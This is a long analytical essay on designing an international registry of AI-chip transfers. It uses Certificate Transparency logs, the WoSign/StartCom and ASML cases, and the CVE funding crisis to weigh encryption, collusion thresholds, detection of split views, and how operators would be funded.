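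The seller can encrypt each record so that only inspectors can read it, and the operators can store the result. The records then stay available without relying on their owners. The seller should encrypt each record before it reaches the operator, because the British act allows notices about encryption that an operator applies itself. But the operator can't check an encrypted record for nonsense, and monitors without the key can check only that new records are added without changing old ones. The inspectors' governments also become the weak point, because if ten national inspectorates have the key, any of them could leak everything, including old records that somebody copied years earlier.

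The registry could instead split the decryption key among five operators so that any three can open a record, as the custodians of old shards might do. In Adi Shamir's 1979 method, the registry chooses a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the secret key, and gives each operator one point on it. Any three points determine the parabola, and therefore the key. Two points are consistent with every possible key, so two operators together learn nothing about it. (In practice the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime.) With a suitable encryption scheme, each operator can apply its own share to a record and send the inspector a partial result, so nobody has to assemble the key.

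In the example with five operators, splitting the key cuts the risk of disclosure from 41% to 0.9%, since a government has to compel three operators instead of one. But any three operators can block an inspection, and because inspectors have to ask before they see a record, one operator may warn the owner. Opening a random sample of records every month would reveal less about what inspectors are looking for. A Chinese operator might need Beijing's approval before sending partial results to foreign inspectors, because of the ban in Article 36.

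Splitting the key seems the best of the three remedies if inspectors need to search the records, and salted hashes are enough if they only want to check documents that owners show them. The registry could use both. Operators in many countries would sign logs of hashes, and a smaller group would store the encrypted records and the key shares. The registry would still have to trust that no three members of that group would secretly cooperate, since they could decrypt a copy offline without leaving a trace in the log.

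### Are allies independent of each other?

Dutch export controls are a useful test because they cover the machines that make advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. After American lobbying, the Dutch government let a licence to ship one to China lapse in 2019. In 2023, after talks with the United States and Japan, it began requiring licences for some of ASML's older models too. By the start of 2024 it had partly revoked a licence it had already granted. The United States also applied its own rules to some of the machines because they contained American parts.

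A Dutch legal seat therefore did not protect ASML's Chinese customers from American policy. The Dutch government acted under its own law and gave its own security reasons, so no foreign order had to be enforceable in the Netherlands. It could similarly require a Dutch log operator to refuse Chinese records. If the operator used American software or cloud servers, those might give Washington a second means of pressure, as American parts did with ASML.

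On the other hand, the restrictions took years of negotiation, and the Dutch government announced its main rules publicly. Refusing an export licence is normal for a government, but asking a Dutch minister to secretly order a company to sign false records under a treaty is a much bigger request, which the minister might refuse. The ASML case is good evidence that allies will exclude the same parties, but it provides little evidence about whether they would falsify records for each other.

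Allies also help each other obtain data. The CLOUD Act allows agreements under which foreign police can seek evidence directly from American companies, and Britain has had one in force since 2022. Neutral countries sometimes act with these allies too, as Switzerland did when it adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia that same year.

A registry could treat allies as separate when it plans for power cuts, bankruptcies and software faults, but it should count them as one bloc when it decides whose receipts to require or who gets a share of the decryption key. If American, British and Dutch operators had three of the five shares, their governments could open every record without asking anyone else. Giving two shares to operators in each rival bloc and one to an operator in a state outside both would prevent this, although both blocs would put a lot of pressure on the operator with the fifth share.

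## Could operators collude, and how many must sign to prevent it?

Counting operators by bloc works only if the registry knows who controls each one, and owners sometimes hide this. WoSign hid its purchase of StartCom, an Israeli competitor, from browser makers for about ten months.

### How WoSign hid its ownership of StartCom

*WoSign's Ownership of StartCom* (Markham 2016) sets out Mozilla's findings. Companies named StartCom CA Ltd appeared in Hong Kong in August 2015 and in Britain about two weeks later. Around 1 November, the 15 shareholders of StartCom, the Israeli company, transferred all their shares to the British company. WoSign owned the Hong Kong company, which owned the British one. WoSign's chief executive, Richard Wang, was the sole director in Hong Kong and Israel and one of two directors in Britain.

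All of this was legal, and anyone could look it up in the company registers of the three places. But Mozilla required certificate authorities to report changes of ownership, and neither company did. When Mozilla asked in February 2016, Wang said that StartCom's legal ownership had not changed. In September Wang still described the companies as "two independent company", and after Markham published the findings a week later, Wang replied that the transaction was not finished. StartCom had meanwhile threatened legal action against a former employee who tried to draw attention to the purchase.

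Both companies also voted in the CA/Browser Forum, the industry body where certificate authorities and browser makers agree common rules. The forum gives affiliated companies one vote between them, but WoSign and StartCom each voted on seven ballots after the purchase, and they supplied both endorsers for one of these. Their votes never decided a result. Whalley (2016), in *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates*, added for Google that StartCom had replaced its infrastructure, staff, policies and issuing systems with WoSign's, so the two had merged their operations as well as their ownership.

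Each company also had a Certificate Transparency (CT) log. Chrome's list gained WoSign's log in late August 2016 (Percival 2016, *Adds WoSign log to CT logs list*) and StartCom's straight afterwards (Smith 2016, *Add StartCom log to list of known CT Logs*). Both logs had passed 90 days of monitoring, which tests whether a log works but not who owns it. There was at least one public clue that the companies were connected. Peter Kurrasch, who took part in the Mozilla discussion, noticed that somebody had amended StartCom's log application to cover WoSign's certificates as well.

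At the time, Chrome's CT policy also required a receipt from a Google log, so WoSign and StartCom could not have satisfied it by themselves. Under the present policy they could have, because Chrome relies on operators to declare that they are independent. Mozilla's ownership rule also relied on companies to report themselves, and it failed when WoSign and StartCom hid their ownership ties.

### Can anyone test for independence?

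Chrome's 2014 policy defined two logs as independent if they did not share infrastructure or administrative access. Chrome never enforced this requirement, and Sleevi (2015), in *Proposed May 2015 CT Policy Update*, proposed dropping it because its scope was unclear. For example, two logs might rent servers from the same cloud company, buy the same hardware or be in the same jurisdiction. Sleevi also asked whether two logs would be independent if their operators were married to each other, and whether anyone would find out.

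Chrome instead required a receipt from a Google log. Ben Laurie, one of CT's inventors, explained that it is hard to tell whether two logs are independent unless you run one of them yourself. Running a log reassured Google, but Sigbjørn Vik of the browser maker Opera pointed out that it did nothing for people outside the company.

Vik wanted at least one log to be under a different government from the certificate authority, so that no government could force both to cooperate. Under the proposal, operators would declare every country from which someone could access their private keys. Two countries would count as separate if an order from one had to go through the other's courts. Laurie asked which countries an operator renting servers from Amazon should declare, since some governments could coerce Amazon. Sleevi added that extradition treaties and EU membership blur the boundaries between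 jurisdictions, and that no browser could check such a rule automatically.

These objections are good for a browser but weaker for a chip registry. A registry with a dozen operators could have people spend weeks examining each one every year. Vik's test seems too generous in another way, since the Netherlands has its own courts and still restricted ASML's exports after American lobbying. The registry would have to judge political influence as well as court orders, and members would argue about the results.

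When StartCom wanted to return, Mozilla set a stricter test by telling it to show that WoSign had no control over it, "people or code". A registry could make applicants produce their share registers and lists of their directors, staff with access to the signing key, and suppliers of software and servers. These records would have quickly revealed WoSign's control of StartCom. They would not reveal that a security agency had secretly recruited an operator's chief engineer, so the registry should set a signing threshold that still prevents collusion if it has misjudged one or two operators.

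### How outsiders could catch colluding operators

The usual way to test a log is to submit certificates and see whether they appear. Ristić points out that this works only if there is no malice, because colluding operators would publish the test certificates and hide the one they cared about. To catch this, somebody has to find the hidden certificate's receipt and check it.

A false receipt is useful only if its owner can show it to a party that would otherwise refuse the certificate. That party is also able to check the receipt. On the web, it is the browser. But most browsers do not ask logs for inclusion proofs, because each request would tell the log operator which website the user was visiting (Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues, *SoK*, 2022).

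Chrome works around this by auditing receipts through Google. *Opt-in SCT Auditing* (Stark and Thompson, 2020) describes a version for users who agree to share data. Their browsers send Google some of the receipts they encounter, and Google checks whether the certificates are in the logs. These audits caught the missing DigiCert certificates in 2025.

Users who have not agreed to share data need more privacy. A browser can send only the first few characters of a hash, as browsers already do to look up dangerous websites. The server returns every hash that starts with those characters, and the browser checks them for the full hash. This reveals only that the user was interested in one of several entries. Meiklejohn and colleagues found that many proposals for auditing receipts covered only this lookup, and not how a browser could privately report a certificate that turned out to be missing.

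Chrome also sends browsers a list of 1,024 popular receipts, presumably so they don't have to send queries about the best-known websites. Lehmkuhl wondered whether most users therefore make very few checks, if any (Thompson and Lehmkuhl 2024, *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*). An attacker who used a false certificate against one person might well escape the audits.

Customs offices could check logs more thoroughly than browsers do, because they would handle thousands of receipts a day instead of billions and could ask for an inclusion proof every time. Andrew Ayer notes on agwa.name (2018) that by the time a browser discovers a missing certificate, it is too late to abort the connection, but a customs officer can keep a crate of chips in a warehouse for another day while waiting for the proof. An inspector who wanted to keep an interest in chip 4417 secret could send only the first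 ten bits of its entry's hash. The operator of a log with a million entries would return about a thousand matches and would not know which one the inspector wanted.

An inclusion proof does not rule out a split view, in which the operator shows different versions of the log to different parties. Educated Guesswork (2023), a blog, contrasts Certificate Transparency as it exists with an ideal system in which every participant sees the same list. To get closer to that ideal, participants have to compare tree heads. If Kenya and Brazil hold signed tree heads for the same log with the same number of entries but different hashes, the signatures prove the operator's fraud. If one tree head is for a longer log, they can ask for a consistency proof, which the operator can produce only if the longer log extends the shorter one. To avoid detection, an operator that has split its log must therefore maintain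 both versions and never show either group the other's version.

In 2015 Sleevi wrote that Chrome was working on private ways for users to exchange tree heads, but in 2026 Ayer still considered them missing. This is hard mostly because browsers have billions of users to protect. Every evening, thirty national inspectorates could each publish the tree heads they had seen, at almost no cost.

### Witness networks in 2026

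Witnesses make this comparison routine, because an honest witness countersigns only one version of a log. But a chip registry could not simply hire an existing network of witnesses, since few are ready for serious use. In April 2026 Google had witnesses for development and staging, the last stage of testing before production, and was still preparing one for production. IPng had tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests a second, but in November it had no launch date for its production witness. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that the witness has a decent chance of running into bugs, and that nobody is paged when it goes down.

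Sigsum, the transparency-log project, does have production witnesses. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes the project's first ready-made policy for real use, which lists three witnesses run by Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis, companies with the same parent. Rudberg calls this a weakness and expects later policies to add more independent witnesses. The arrangement resembles WoSign and StartCom's, except that Sigsum discloses the shared ownership to its users, who can count the three witnesses as one, as Transparency.dev does with Google's 15 devices.

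Sigsum never changes a published policy. It issues a new one under a new name, so that a proof that passed before will always pass. A chip registry should be more careful, because if it later discovered that two of its operators had the same owner, it would want holders of old receipts to get new ones under a stricter policy.

### How many receipts, with separate logs?

Suppose the registry has *n* operators with separate logs, and one bloc controls *b* of them. A transfer needs receipts from *k* operators.

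The bloc can hide a transfer if it can supply all *k* receipts itself. If the registry demands at least one more receipt than the bloc has operators, somebody outside the bloc must sign, and an honest operator will publish what it signs:

k ≥ b + 1

The bloc can also refuse to sign. The seller then has to find *k* receipts among the other operators, of which there are *n* − *b*:

k ≤ n − b

A value of *k* can meet both limits only if the operators outside the bloc outnumber those inside it (b + 1 ≤ n − b, or n ≥ 2b + 1).

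With nine operators in three equal blocs, *b* is 3, so *k* can be 4, 5 or 6. If the registry requires four receipts and one bloc refuses to sign, six operators remain and two of those can be offline. But a bloc that secretly owns a fourth operator can hide any transfer. If the registry requires six receipts, a bloc would need three secret operators to hide a transfer, but all registrations would stop if the bloc refused to sign and one other operator went offline. Five seems the best choice, because a bloc with one secret operator could neither hide transfers nor block them.

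CT's eight operators of October 2025 do not meet the requirement. If four are American, *k* must be at least 5 to stop the United States from compelling them to hide a record and at most 4 to stop it from compelling them to block one, so no threshold prevents both. CT's actual threshold, usually two, stops American operators from blocking certificates but not from hiding one together. It works well against China because TrustAsia is the only Chinese operator, and any threshold from 2 to 7 would do.

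One more operator from outside the American bloc would be enough, with a threshold of five. If Sectigo counts as American because of its owner, CT would need three such operators instead of one, and a threshold of six. Either number is small, but CT took about six years to grow from five operators to eight.

The calculation assumes that all operators outside the bloc are honest and that somebody reads their logs. It also leaves out double sales, which are a problem for chips but not for certificates. A dealer could sell chip 4417 to two buyers and collect four receipts for each sale from a different set of operators. Both buyers would have valid receipts, and no operator would have seen both sales. Monitors who read all the logs would find the double sale, but only afterwards. To prevent double sales, any two sets of *k* operators must have an honest member in common who can refuse the later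 sale, which takes as many operators as a shared log does.

### How many countersignatures, with one shared log?

In *Merkle Tree Certificates (a.k.a. Photosynthesis)*, a discussion of the design Google has chosen for quantum-resistant certificates, one participant describes replacing a quorum of logs with a quorum of cosigners, who all sign the same tree. According to the discussion, if a certificate authority splits its log, each mirror (a cosigner with a full copy) can follow only one version, and browsers ignore any version that too few mirrors have signed. The threshold determines whether two versions could both get enough signatures.

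Suppose there are *n* cosigners, of which one bloc controls *b*, and a tree head needs *q* countersignatures. For customs offices to accept two different histories, each history needs *q* signatures. Together that is 2q signatures from only *n* cosigners, so at least 2q − n cosigners must have signed both. Honest ones never do this. The fraud is therefore impossible if the overlap is larger than the bloc:

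2q − n > b

To prevent a veto, the cosigners outside the bloc must again be enough without it:

q ≤ n − b

Putting the largest permitted *q* into the first formula gives 2(n − b) − n > b, which simplifies to n > 3b. The registry therefore needs at least 3b + 1 cosigners. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease found the same limit in 1982 for the Byzantine generals problem, in which loyal generals must agree on a plan even though some generals are traitors.

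Nine cosigners in three equal blocs cannot both prevent a split view, in which different parties are shown different histories, and keep the log running when one bloc refuses to sign. Preventing a split view would take at least seven countersignatures, but a refusal leaves only six cosigners. Suppose the registry requires six. The Chinese bloc could sign two histories, one in which chip 4417 stayed in Chile and one in which it moved to a secret laboratory, and show one to the American bloc and the other to a neutral bloc. Each history would get six signatures, and both honest blocs would believe theirs was the only one.

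With twelve cosigners in four blocs of three, a threshold of eight or nine countersignatures works. At eight, any two accepted histories must have at least four signers in common, and the dishonest bloc has only three. If that bloc refuses to sign, nine cosigners remain, so a threshold of eight allows one to be offline, while a threshold of nine requires all of them to be working. The difference matters because even well-run services have outages, and Clements says Chrome will ask mirrors for the same 99% uptime as logs.

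Separate logs need fewer operators because nobody has to agree on a single history. A transfer counts as published if it appears in any honest log. In a shared log, the organisation that adds entries can also refuse a record before any cosigner sees it, and no number of cosigners can fix this. The registry would have to let sellers submit records to another organisation with its own log, or rotate the job of adding entries among the blocs.

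### Counting blocs instead of operators

The registry could count blocs instead of operators and require receipts from any two of the three. With separate logs, no bloc could hide a transfer alone, because an operator from another bloc would have to sign. A single bloc couldn't stop a transfer either, because the other two could supply the receipts. A seller would need only two receipts instead of four or five, and a bloc would gain nothing by setting up more operators.

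However, this rule makes a concealed owner much more dangerous. If China secretly controlled one operator that the registry had classed as neutral, that operator and any Chinese one could together hide a transfer. Requiring two receipts from each of two blocs would fix this, because China would need to control two neutral operators. Each bloc could also still supply its two receipts if one of its three operators was down. The registry would still have to assign every operator to a bloc, while a plain threshold of five only requires it to estimate how large the biggest bloc could be.

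For a shared log, the registry should require signatures from three of the four blocs, with two of the three operators signing in each. If only one operator per bloc had to sign, two honest operators in the same bloc might see different histories and each sign the one it saw. Any two pairs from the same bloc share an operator, who, if honest, would refuse to sign a second history. Requiring two operators from each of three blocs takes six signatures instead of eight.

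A stricter rule would require a receipt from every bloc. No transfer could then stay secret from any of them, but each bloc would have a veto. Vik raised this problem in 2015, when Chrome proposed to require a receipt from Google. He pointed out that if Google's logs failed to accept connections from Russia for a weekend, Russian certificate authorities could not issue usable certificates, while their foreign competitors still could. Laurie replied that Chrome would change its policy if Google's logs stopped accepting certificates. A treaty body with Chinese and American members could hardly change its policy that quickly, especially if one of them had caused the problem on purpose.

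### What happens when two blocs cooperate?

If two of the three blocs collude, they have six of the nine operators. Under any threshold from 4 to 6, they can hide a transfer from the third bloc. They can also block a transfer, because the other three operators are too few to meet the threshold. Requiring receipts from any two blocs fails in the same way. Requiring receipts from all three prevents the two from hiding anything from the third, but any one bloc can still block a transfer.

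With three blocs, any rule must either require the third bloc's signature on a transfer, which gives that bloc a veto, or let the other two leave it out. Accepting a substitute receipt when the third bloc refuses to sign would not help, because the other two could falsely claim that they had asked for its signature.

The registry would need more blocs to withstand two cooperating ones:

| Operators or cosigners | Number one side controls | Receipts needed, separate logs | Countersignatures needed, shared log |
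|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (CT in October 2025) | 4 | No number works | No number works |
| 9 in three equal blocs | 3 | 4 to 6 | No number works |
| 12 in four equal blocs | 3 | 4 to 9 | 8 or 9 |
| 12 in four equal blocs, two cooperating | 6 | No number works | No number works |
| 15 in five equal blocs, two cooperating | 6 | 7 to 9 | No number works |
| 21 in seven equal blocs, two cooperating | 6 | 7 to 15 | 14 or 15 |

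It would be hard to find five groups of states that are this independent of one another and also willing to run operators, and it is doubtful that seven exist.

Rival blocs have less reason than allies to collude, since each wants to know what the other is buying, but they might still do it. The United States and China could both want a few military data centres left out of the registry, and each could agree to sign for the other's hidden chips. They would lose some information about each other, but smaller states would lose more. A third bloc of smaller states would therefore have good reason to demand that every transfer have one of its signatures, though the great powers would dislike giving it a veto.

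### Why detection needs less than prevention

The registry can prevent false records if it has enough honest operators that every valid set of signatures includes at least one. One honest outsider with the right evidence can detect a false record afterwards. Suppose all nine operators sign receipts for a transfer but publish nothing. If a Kenyan customs officer sees those receipts and asks for inclusion proofs, the operators cannot produce any, and the signed receipts are evidence against them. If they show Kenya a special version of their logs, comparing Kenya's tree heads with Brazil's will reveal the discrepancy. A corrupt majority could not erase the signatures, but it could stop the registry from expelling anyone.

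Certificate Transparency (CT) depends mainly on this. Sleevi wrote that the design expects some logs to be hostile, but leaves them so little room to hide anything that an attack is hardly worth attempting. Vik objected that a government could take over all of one person's internet connections, show that person a false certificate, and confiscate the computer before anybody else saw the evidence. Sleevi accepted that a completely isolated user could not report a split log. But isolating somebody that thoroughly takes substantial resources, and Sleevi thought an attacker who had them would find it easier to break into the computer.

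Isolation could be easy for chips because the receipts for a domestic sale would never normally leave the country. Hiding the sale would not require anyone to cut a connection or confiscate anything.

Random checks help only if the hidden receipts can turn up in them. If a state hides 500 transfers and foreign inspectors see a random 1% of all receipts, the chance that they see at least one of the hidden ones is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. With 50 hidden transfers, it falls to 39.5%. But a state would keep inspectors away from those receipts, so the real chance could be close to zero.

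A laboratory might also use hidden chips for months before anyone noticed, and nobody could undo the training it had done with them, whereas a bank can replace a false certificate within hours. The registry should therefore be strictest about requiring foreign signatures for domestic sales. It could accept a lower threshold for exports, because a customs office in another country will check them anyway.

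## Who would pay the operators, and what happens if the money stops?

A chip registry that requires six receipts from nine operators works only while at least six of them can pay their bills. Anyone who covers most of an operator's costs also has a way to control it, by threatening to stop paying, even without owning it or having any legal power over it.

### Who pays for certificate logs

Certificate Transparency (CT) has no common fund. Each operator pays for its own logs, usually because its business depends on them. Ristić (2025) points out in *Waiting for Static CT Logs* that certificate authorities used to issue certificates independently, but now have to stop if they can't collect enough receipts. DigiCert, Sectigo and TrustAsia sell certificates, so they have good reason to keep some logs running. Google and Cloudflare can easily afford to run logs, and both have reasons to do so: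 Google needs them to protect Chrome's users, and Cloudflare's customers need certificates for their websites.

The smaller operators have weaker commercial reasons to run logs. Let's Encrypt gives its certificates away, and its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* page includes an appeal for sponsors and donations. Geomys pays for its Tuscolo log itself. When Valsorda announced the log, one aim was to show how cheap a static log could be. Geomys promised to keep it running even if no one else contributed.

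A chip registry might find some volunteers in the same way. Nvidia or a large cloud company might run a log because it couldn't sell or install chips without receipts. But these companies are parties to the transfers, and most of them are American. Nobody has a similar commercial reason to run a log in Brazil or Kenya, where the registry would most need operators.

### Why certificate logs became cheaper

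Let's Encrypt's logs cost close to seven figures a year in cloud services, according to Aas, who mainly blamed the databases behind its older logs, called Oak. Each Oak shard held 7 to 10 terabytes. Whenever a monitor asked for entries or a proof, Let's Encrypt's servers had to look up the data and assemble an answer. Monitors that tried to download everything sometimes overloaded the database, so Let's Encrypt needed large machines with fast disks and a lot of memory. One of its test logs had also failed when it reached the database software's 16-tebibyte limit.

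A static log stores the same tree in files called tiles, each containing 256 hashes or 256 certificates. A full tile never changes, so any web server or cheap storage service can serve copies, and monitors compute the proofs themselves from the hashes. The operator needs special software only to add new entries. Parts of the design come from a log of software packages for the Go programming language, according to Let's Encrypt's *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025), so there is no obvious reason it wouldn't work for chips.

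Let's Encrypt closed Oak in stages. In August 2025 it revised the closing dates so that browsers would trust its new static logs, Sycamore and Willow, before Oak stopped accepting certificates. The revised plan gave about six months' notice of the final shutdown on 28 February 2026. In *Let's Encrypt Oak Logs going Read-Only*, McPherrin (2025) reported in early December that many certificate authorities were already using the new logs, and confirmed on 11 December that Oak was read-only.

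The Tuscolo log cost Geomys £7,760 a year, or about $10,350, when it opened in May 2025. Data-centre space, bandwidth and support cost £500 a month, and the rest was the £5,250 price of the hardware spread over about three years. benjojo, whose company Port 179 hosts the server, expected the log to cost about one-fiftieth as much to run as those in the large commercial clouds.

The comparison with Let's Encrypt makes static logs look somewhat cheaper than they are. The Tuscolo figure does not appear to include Valsorda's own time, and the log has become much busier. In April 2026 it needed about 250 megabits per second of bandwidth, according to Valsorda's *Public Geomys Tuscolo stats* (2026). On 1 November, Geomys' *Tuscolo CT log* showed it sending 1,444 megabits per second to about 2,800 clients, nearly three times the bandwidth included in the original price.

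MerkleMap, a company that keeps a database of more than 18 billion logged certificates, disputes the Let's Encrypt figure. Its *Static Certificate Transparency* calculates that 20 terabytes of database storage would cost $27,600 a year at Amazon's published price. MerkleMap thinks the whole database should cost no more than $200,000 on Amazon's cloud, or less than $20,000 on dedicated machines. The remaining $800,000 of the Let's Encrypt figure would have to be charges for sending data out of the cloud, which Aas never mentioned. MerkleMap also complains that Amazon's cloud business sponsors Let's Encrypt, at a level requiring at least $500,000, and would benefit if logs moved to its file storage.

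Aas did not publish a bill, so outsiders can't settle this. But Aas blamed both the database's size and the powerful machines needed to run a busy database, and MerkleMap's storage calculation leaves out the machines. MerkleMap is more convincing about the price of cloud services. Tuscolo runs on its own hardware, so part of its saving comes from avoiding the cloud, and an older-style log could have saved that money too.

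MerkleMap also objects that a static log can't look up a proof from a hash alone. Aas replies that receipts from static logs include the entry's position, which is enough to find the right tiles. A chip registry's receipts should also include the position, and the registry would need a separate index if inspectors wanted to search by part of a hash.

### What a chip log would cost

*AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, estimates how many chips the main designers ship. Its figures for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei add up to about 6 million chips in the first three quarters of 2024, so the total for the year was probably a little over 8 million. Most of the estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5.

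The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the number of chips shipped had grown as fast, it would reach about 90 million in 2026. The real number is probably much lower, because part of the growth in capacity comes from faster chips. Epoch AI notes Nvidia's disclosure that by October 2025 it had shipped 7 million chips of its two latest generations outside China.

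Even 90 million chips would be a small load. If each changed hands three times in its first year, the registry would gain 270 million entries. Tuscolo added 14.5 million entries a day in late October 2026, and at that rate it would add 270 million in less than three weeks. At Tuscolo's average of about 915 bytes per entry, the registry's entries would fill roughly 250 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

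The people would cost far more. The amounts below are guesses for one operator:

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Server, storage and bandwidth | $20,000 |
| Five staff, so that someone is always on call | $750,000 |
| Security audits, testing and signing devices | $250,000 |
| Lawyers and insurance | $250,000 |
| Savings for emergencies and closure | $230,000 |
| Total | $1,500,000 |

Valsorda thinks one person working business hours could probably meet CT's 99% uptime target. A small team could perhaps run a chip log too, but a foreign agency would find it easier to threaten or recruit one person than five.

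Security reviews would also have to cover setup mistakes as well as break-ins. MerkleMap reported that Sunlight, the software behind Tuscolo, would accept 32 blank characters as the secret from which it derives a signing key, and would then run normally with a key that anyone could guess. Sunlight's author did not consider this a vulnerability, but a chip registry should still pay someone to check for such mistakes. Legal costs are the hardest to predict, since one long legal fight against a government order could use up several years' budget.

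At these prices, nine operators would cost $13.5 million a year.

### A worldwide service with one payer

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that security teams around the world can refer to the same one. Hundreds of organisations assign the numbers, but MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the list, and the US government has always been its only funder. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reported that MITRE warned on 15 April 2025 that its contract would expire the next day. The website would have stayed up, but MITRE would have added no new entries, leaving users with the equivalent of a read-only log.

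CISA, the American cybersecurity agency that pays for the list, extended the contract by 11 months that night, as Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reported. By then some members of the CVE board had announced a new foundation to take over the list, citing old concerns about its dependence on "a single government sponsor". Luxembourg's computer incident centre launched a decentralised alternative, according to The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis*. If the money had stopped, security teams might have had several incompatible sets of numbers. A chip registry could split in the same way, with each successor recording only some of the transfers.

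CISA kept control of the CVE program. Its cybersecurity chief, Andersen, wrote in *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program* that leadership of the program "belongs to this agency" and that privatising it would endanger American lives. Andersen also called CISA a "neutral steward", but Chinese officials would be unlikely to accept a US agency as neutral in a chip registry. CISA said it was looking at ways to diversify the funding. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* proposes a successor that governments, philanthropies and industry would fund together and that foreign governments would help run.

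The CVE list still depends on American money. In January, according to the minutes of the CVE Board (2026), members heard that there would be no funding gap in March, but a member who asked again to see the contract could not get it. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported in March that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract and apparently moved it to a protected part of CISA's budget. Pete Allor, co-founder of the CVE Foundation, then seemed to lose interest in taking over the program.

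In June, DiMolfetta (2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*) reported on a plan to write CISA's role into law and called the events of 2025 a "contracting fiasco". That seems fair, as there is no sign that the government was using the threat of nonpayment as leverage. A single payer can therefore stop a worldwide service by accident. A law might make this less likely, but CISA officials warned that rigid rules could make it harder for the program to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

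The CVE program's costs also support the guess that people cost more than storage. CADE's *CISA extends MITRE's CVE program for 11 months* puts the contract, which also covers some related work, at $57.8 million. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA's CVE program shake-up*, reports that the CVE list had gained more than 67,000 entries in 2026 by mid-September. The Tuscolo log takes about seven minutes to add that many certificates.

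### Nine operators and one large donor

Several operators protect a registry from losing its funding only if they have different funders. Suppose the registry has nine operators and needs six, and each has a 10% chance of closing in a given year. The registry falls short if four or more close. If the closures are independent, the chance of that is about 0.8% a year.

Now suppose one donor funds four of the operators, which stay open as long as it pays, and the donor has a 10% chance of leaving. If it leaves, only five operators remain at most, and the registry falls short at once. If it stays, the registry falls short only if at least four of the other five close. The total risk is

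0.1 + 0.9 × (5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵) ≈ 10%

The registry still has nine names on its list, but it is about as likely to fail as if it had a single operator. Smaller donors do less damage:

| Operators that share the donor | Chance of having fewer than six left |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| 2 | 1.7% |
| 3 | 4.8% |
| 4 | 10% |

If one donor funded four operators, requiring five operators instead of six would cut the risk to about 4%, because the registry could survive losing that donor as long as all the other operators stayed open. The 10% figures are invented, and a donor might withdraw slowly enough for its operators to find other funding.

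A donor could also make demands without withdrawing its money. If it can tell four operators which transfers to refuse, the other five can't supply the six receipts. The registry should therefore count a donor's operators as one bloc, as it does a state's. If the donor is an American foundation, its four operators belong in the American bloc, even if one is in Kenya and another is in Brazil.

### Who gains leverage from each way of paying

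| Source of money | Who gains leverage | How the money could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Levy on each new chip | Whoever collects it, and that party's government | Chip sales fall, or the collector withholds payment |
| Assessed contributions from states | The largest contributors | A state pays late or leaves |
| Endowment | The trustees, and states where the fund keeps its investments | Markets fall, or a government freezes the assets |
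| Each state pays its own operators | Each state, over its own operators | A state has a budget crisis |

At 2024's volume, a levy of about $1.70 per chip would cover the cost of all nine operators. Epoch AI puts the price of an Nvidia H100 at about $25,000, so few buyers would smuggle a chip to avoid the levy. But if chip designers had collected it in the third quarter of 2024, American companies would have collected about 95% of the money, and Nvidia alone nearly half. The US government could threaten the registry's income by giving orders to four companies. Customs or licensing offices in the buyer's country could collect the levy instead, so that no single government controlled most of the money.

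The registry should not pay operators per receipt, because they would earn more by accepting doubtful records, and dealers could take their business to the least careful operator. Equal payments from a common pool would avoid this. The pool would also need savings, because old chips still need records when sales of new ones fall.

States could instead pay according to an agreed scale, as they do for the nuclear test ban organisation. This would let poorer members join cheaply, but the United States and China would probably pay the most, and either could threaten to pay late. Capping any one state's share at, say, 20% would weaken that threat. If a state at the cap stopped paying, a reserve equal to one year's budget could fill the gap for five years.

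Operators with an endowment would not have to ask for money every year. The endowment would need to be about $340 million if the trustees spent 4% of it annually. That is roughly the price of 13,600 H100s, and a group of governments could afford it. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, so China would probably not want the whole endowment held in New York or London. Dividing it among several countries would limit how much any one government could freeze.

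If each state paid its own operators, a rival could not cut off their funding by refusing to contribute. A state would have a lot of influence over the operators it paid, but when the registry sets the number of receipts, it should already assume that each state controls the operators in its territory. The problem is with operators outside the rival blocs. If Kenya couldn't afford an operator and China offered to pay, the registry would have a Kenyan operator funded by China.

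It therefore seems best for the rival blocs to pay for their own operators and for a levy to fund three neutral ones. Those three would together cost $4.5 million a year, or about 56 cents per chip at 2024's volume. The registry should publish who funds each operator and when each funding agreement ends, so that members don't have to ask for secret contracts as the CVE board member did.

### Notice and handover

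Valsorda advises new CT operators to plan on staying for at least three years, but a chip registry would need binding promises. The registry could require operators to give a year's notice before leaving, which would leave time to choose and test a replacement. Funders should have to give the same notice, because an operator can't keep its promise if its funding ends suddenly. An operator in sudden trouble may be unable to give notice, so the registry should hold enough money to run each log for a year and keep it readable for ten years after that.

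Based on the guesses above, that would be $1.5 million plus $200,000 for each operator. At $230,000 a year, saving this amount would take more than seven years, so the founding members would have to provide it at the start. The registry should also keep the money outside the operator's home country, so that the operator's government and creditors would find it harder to seize.

Oak's closure is a good model for a planned handover. The replacement log should be working before the old one stops accepting transfers. The old operator would then sign a final tree head, let foreign custodians copy the records, and keep answering inspectors while owners got new receipts elsewhere. Static files would make the copying easier, since the new host could serve them without the old signing key.

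The replacement operator should start a new log with its own key rather than continue the old log from a backup. Valsorda warns that such backups are useless because restoring one returns the log to an earlier state. Any receipts issued since the backup would then refer to missing entries, and new entries could produce tree heads that contradict the old ones.

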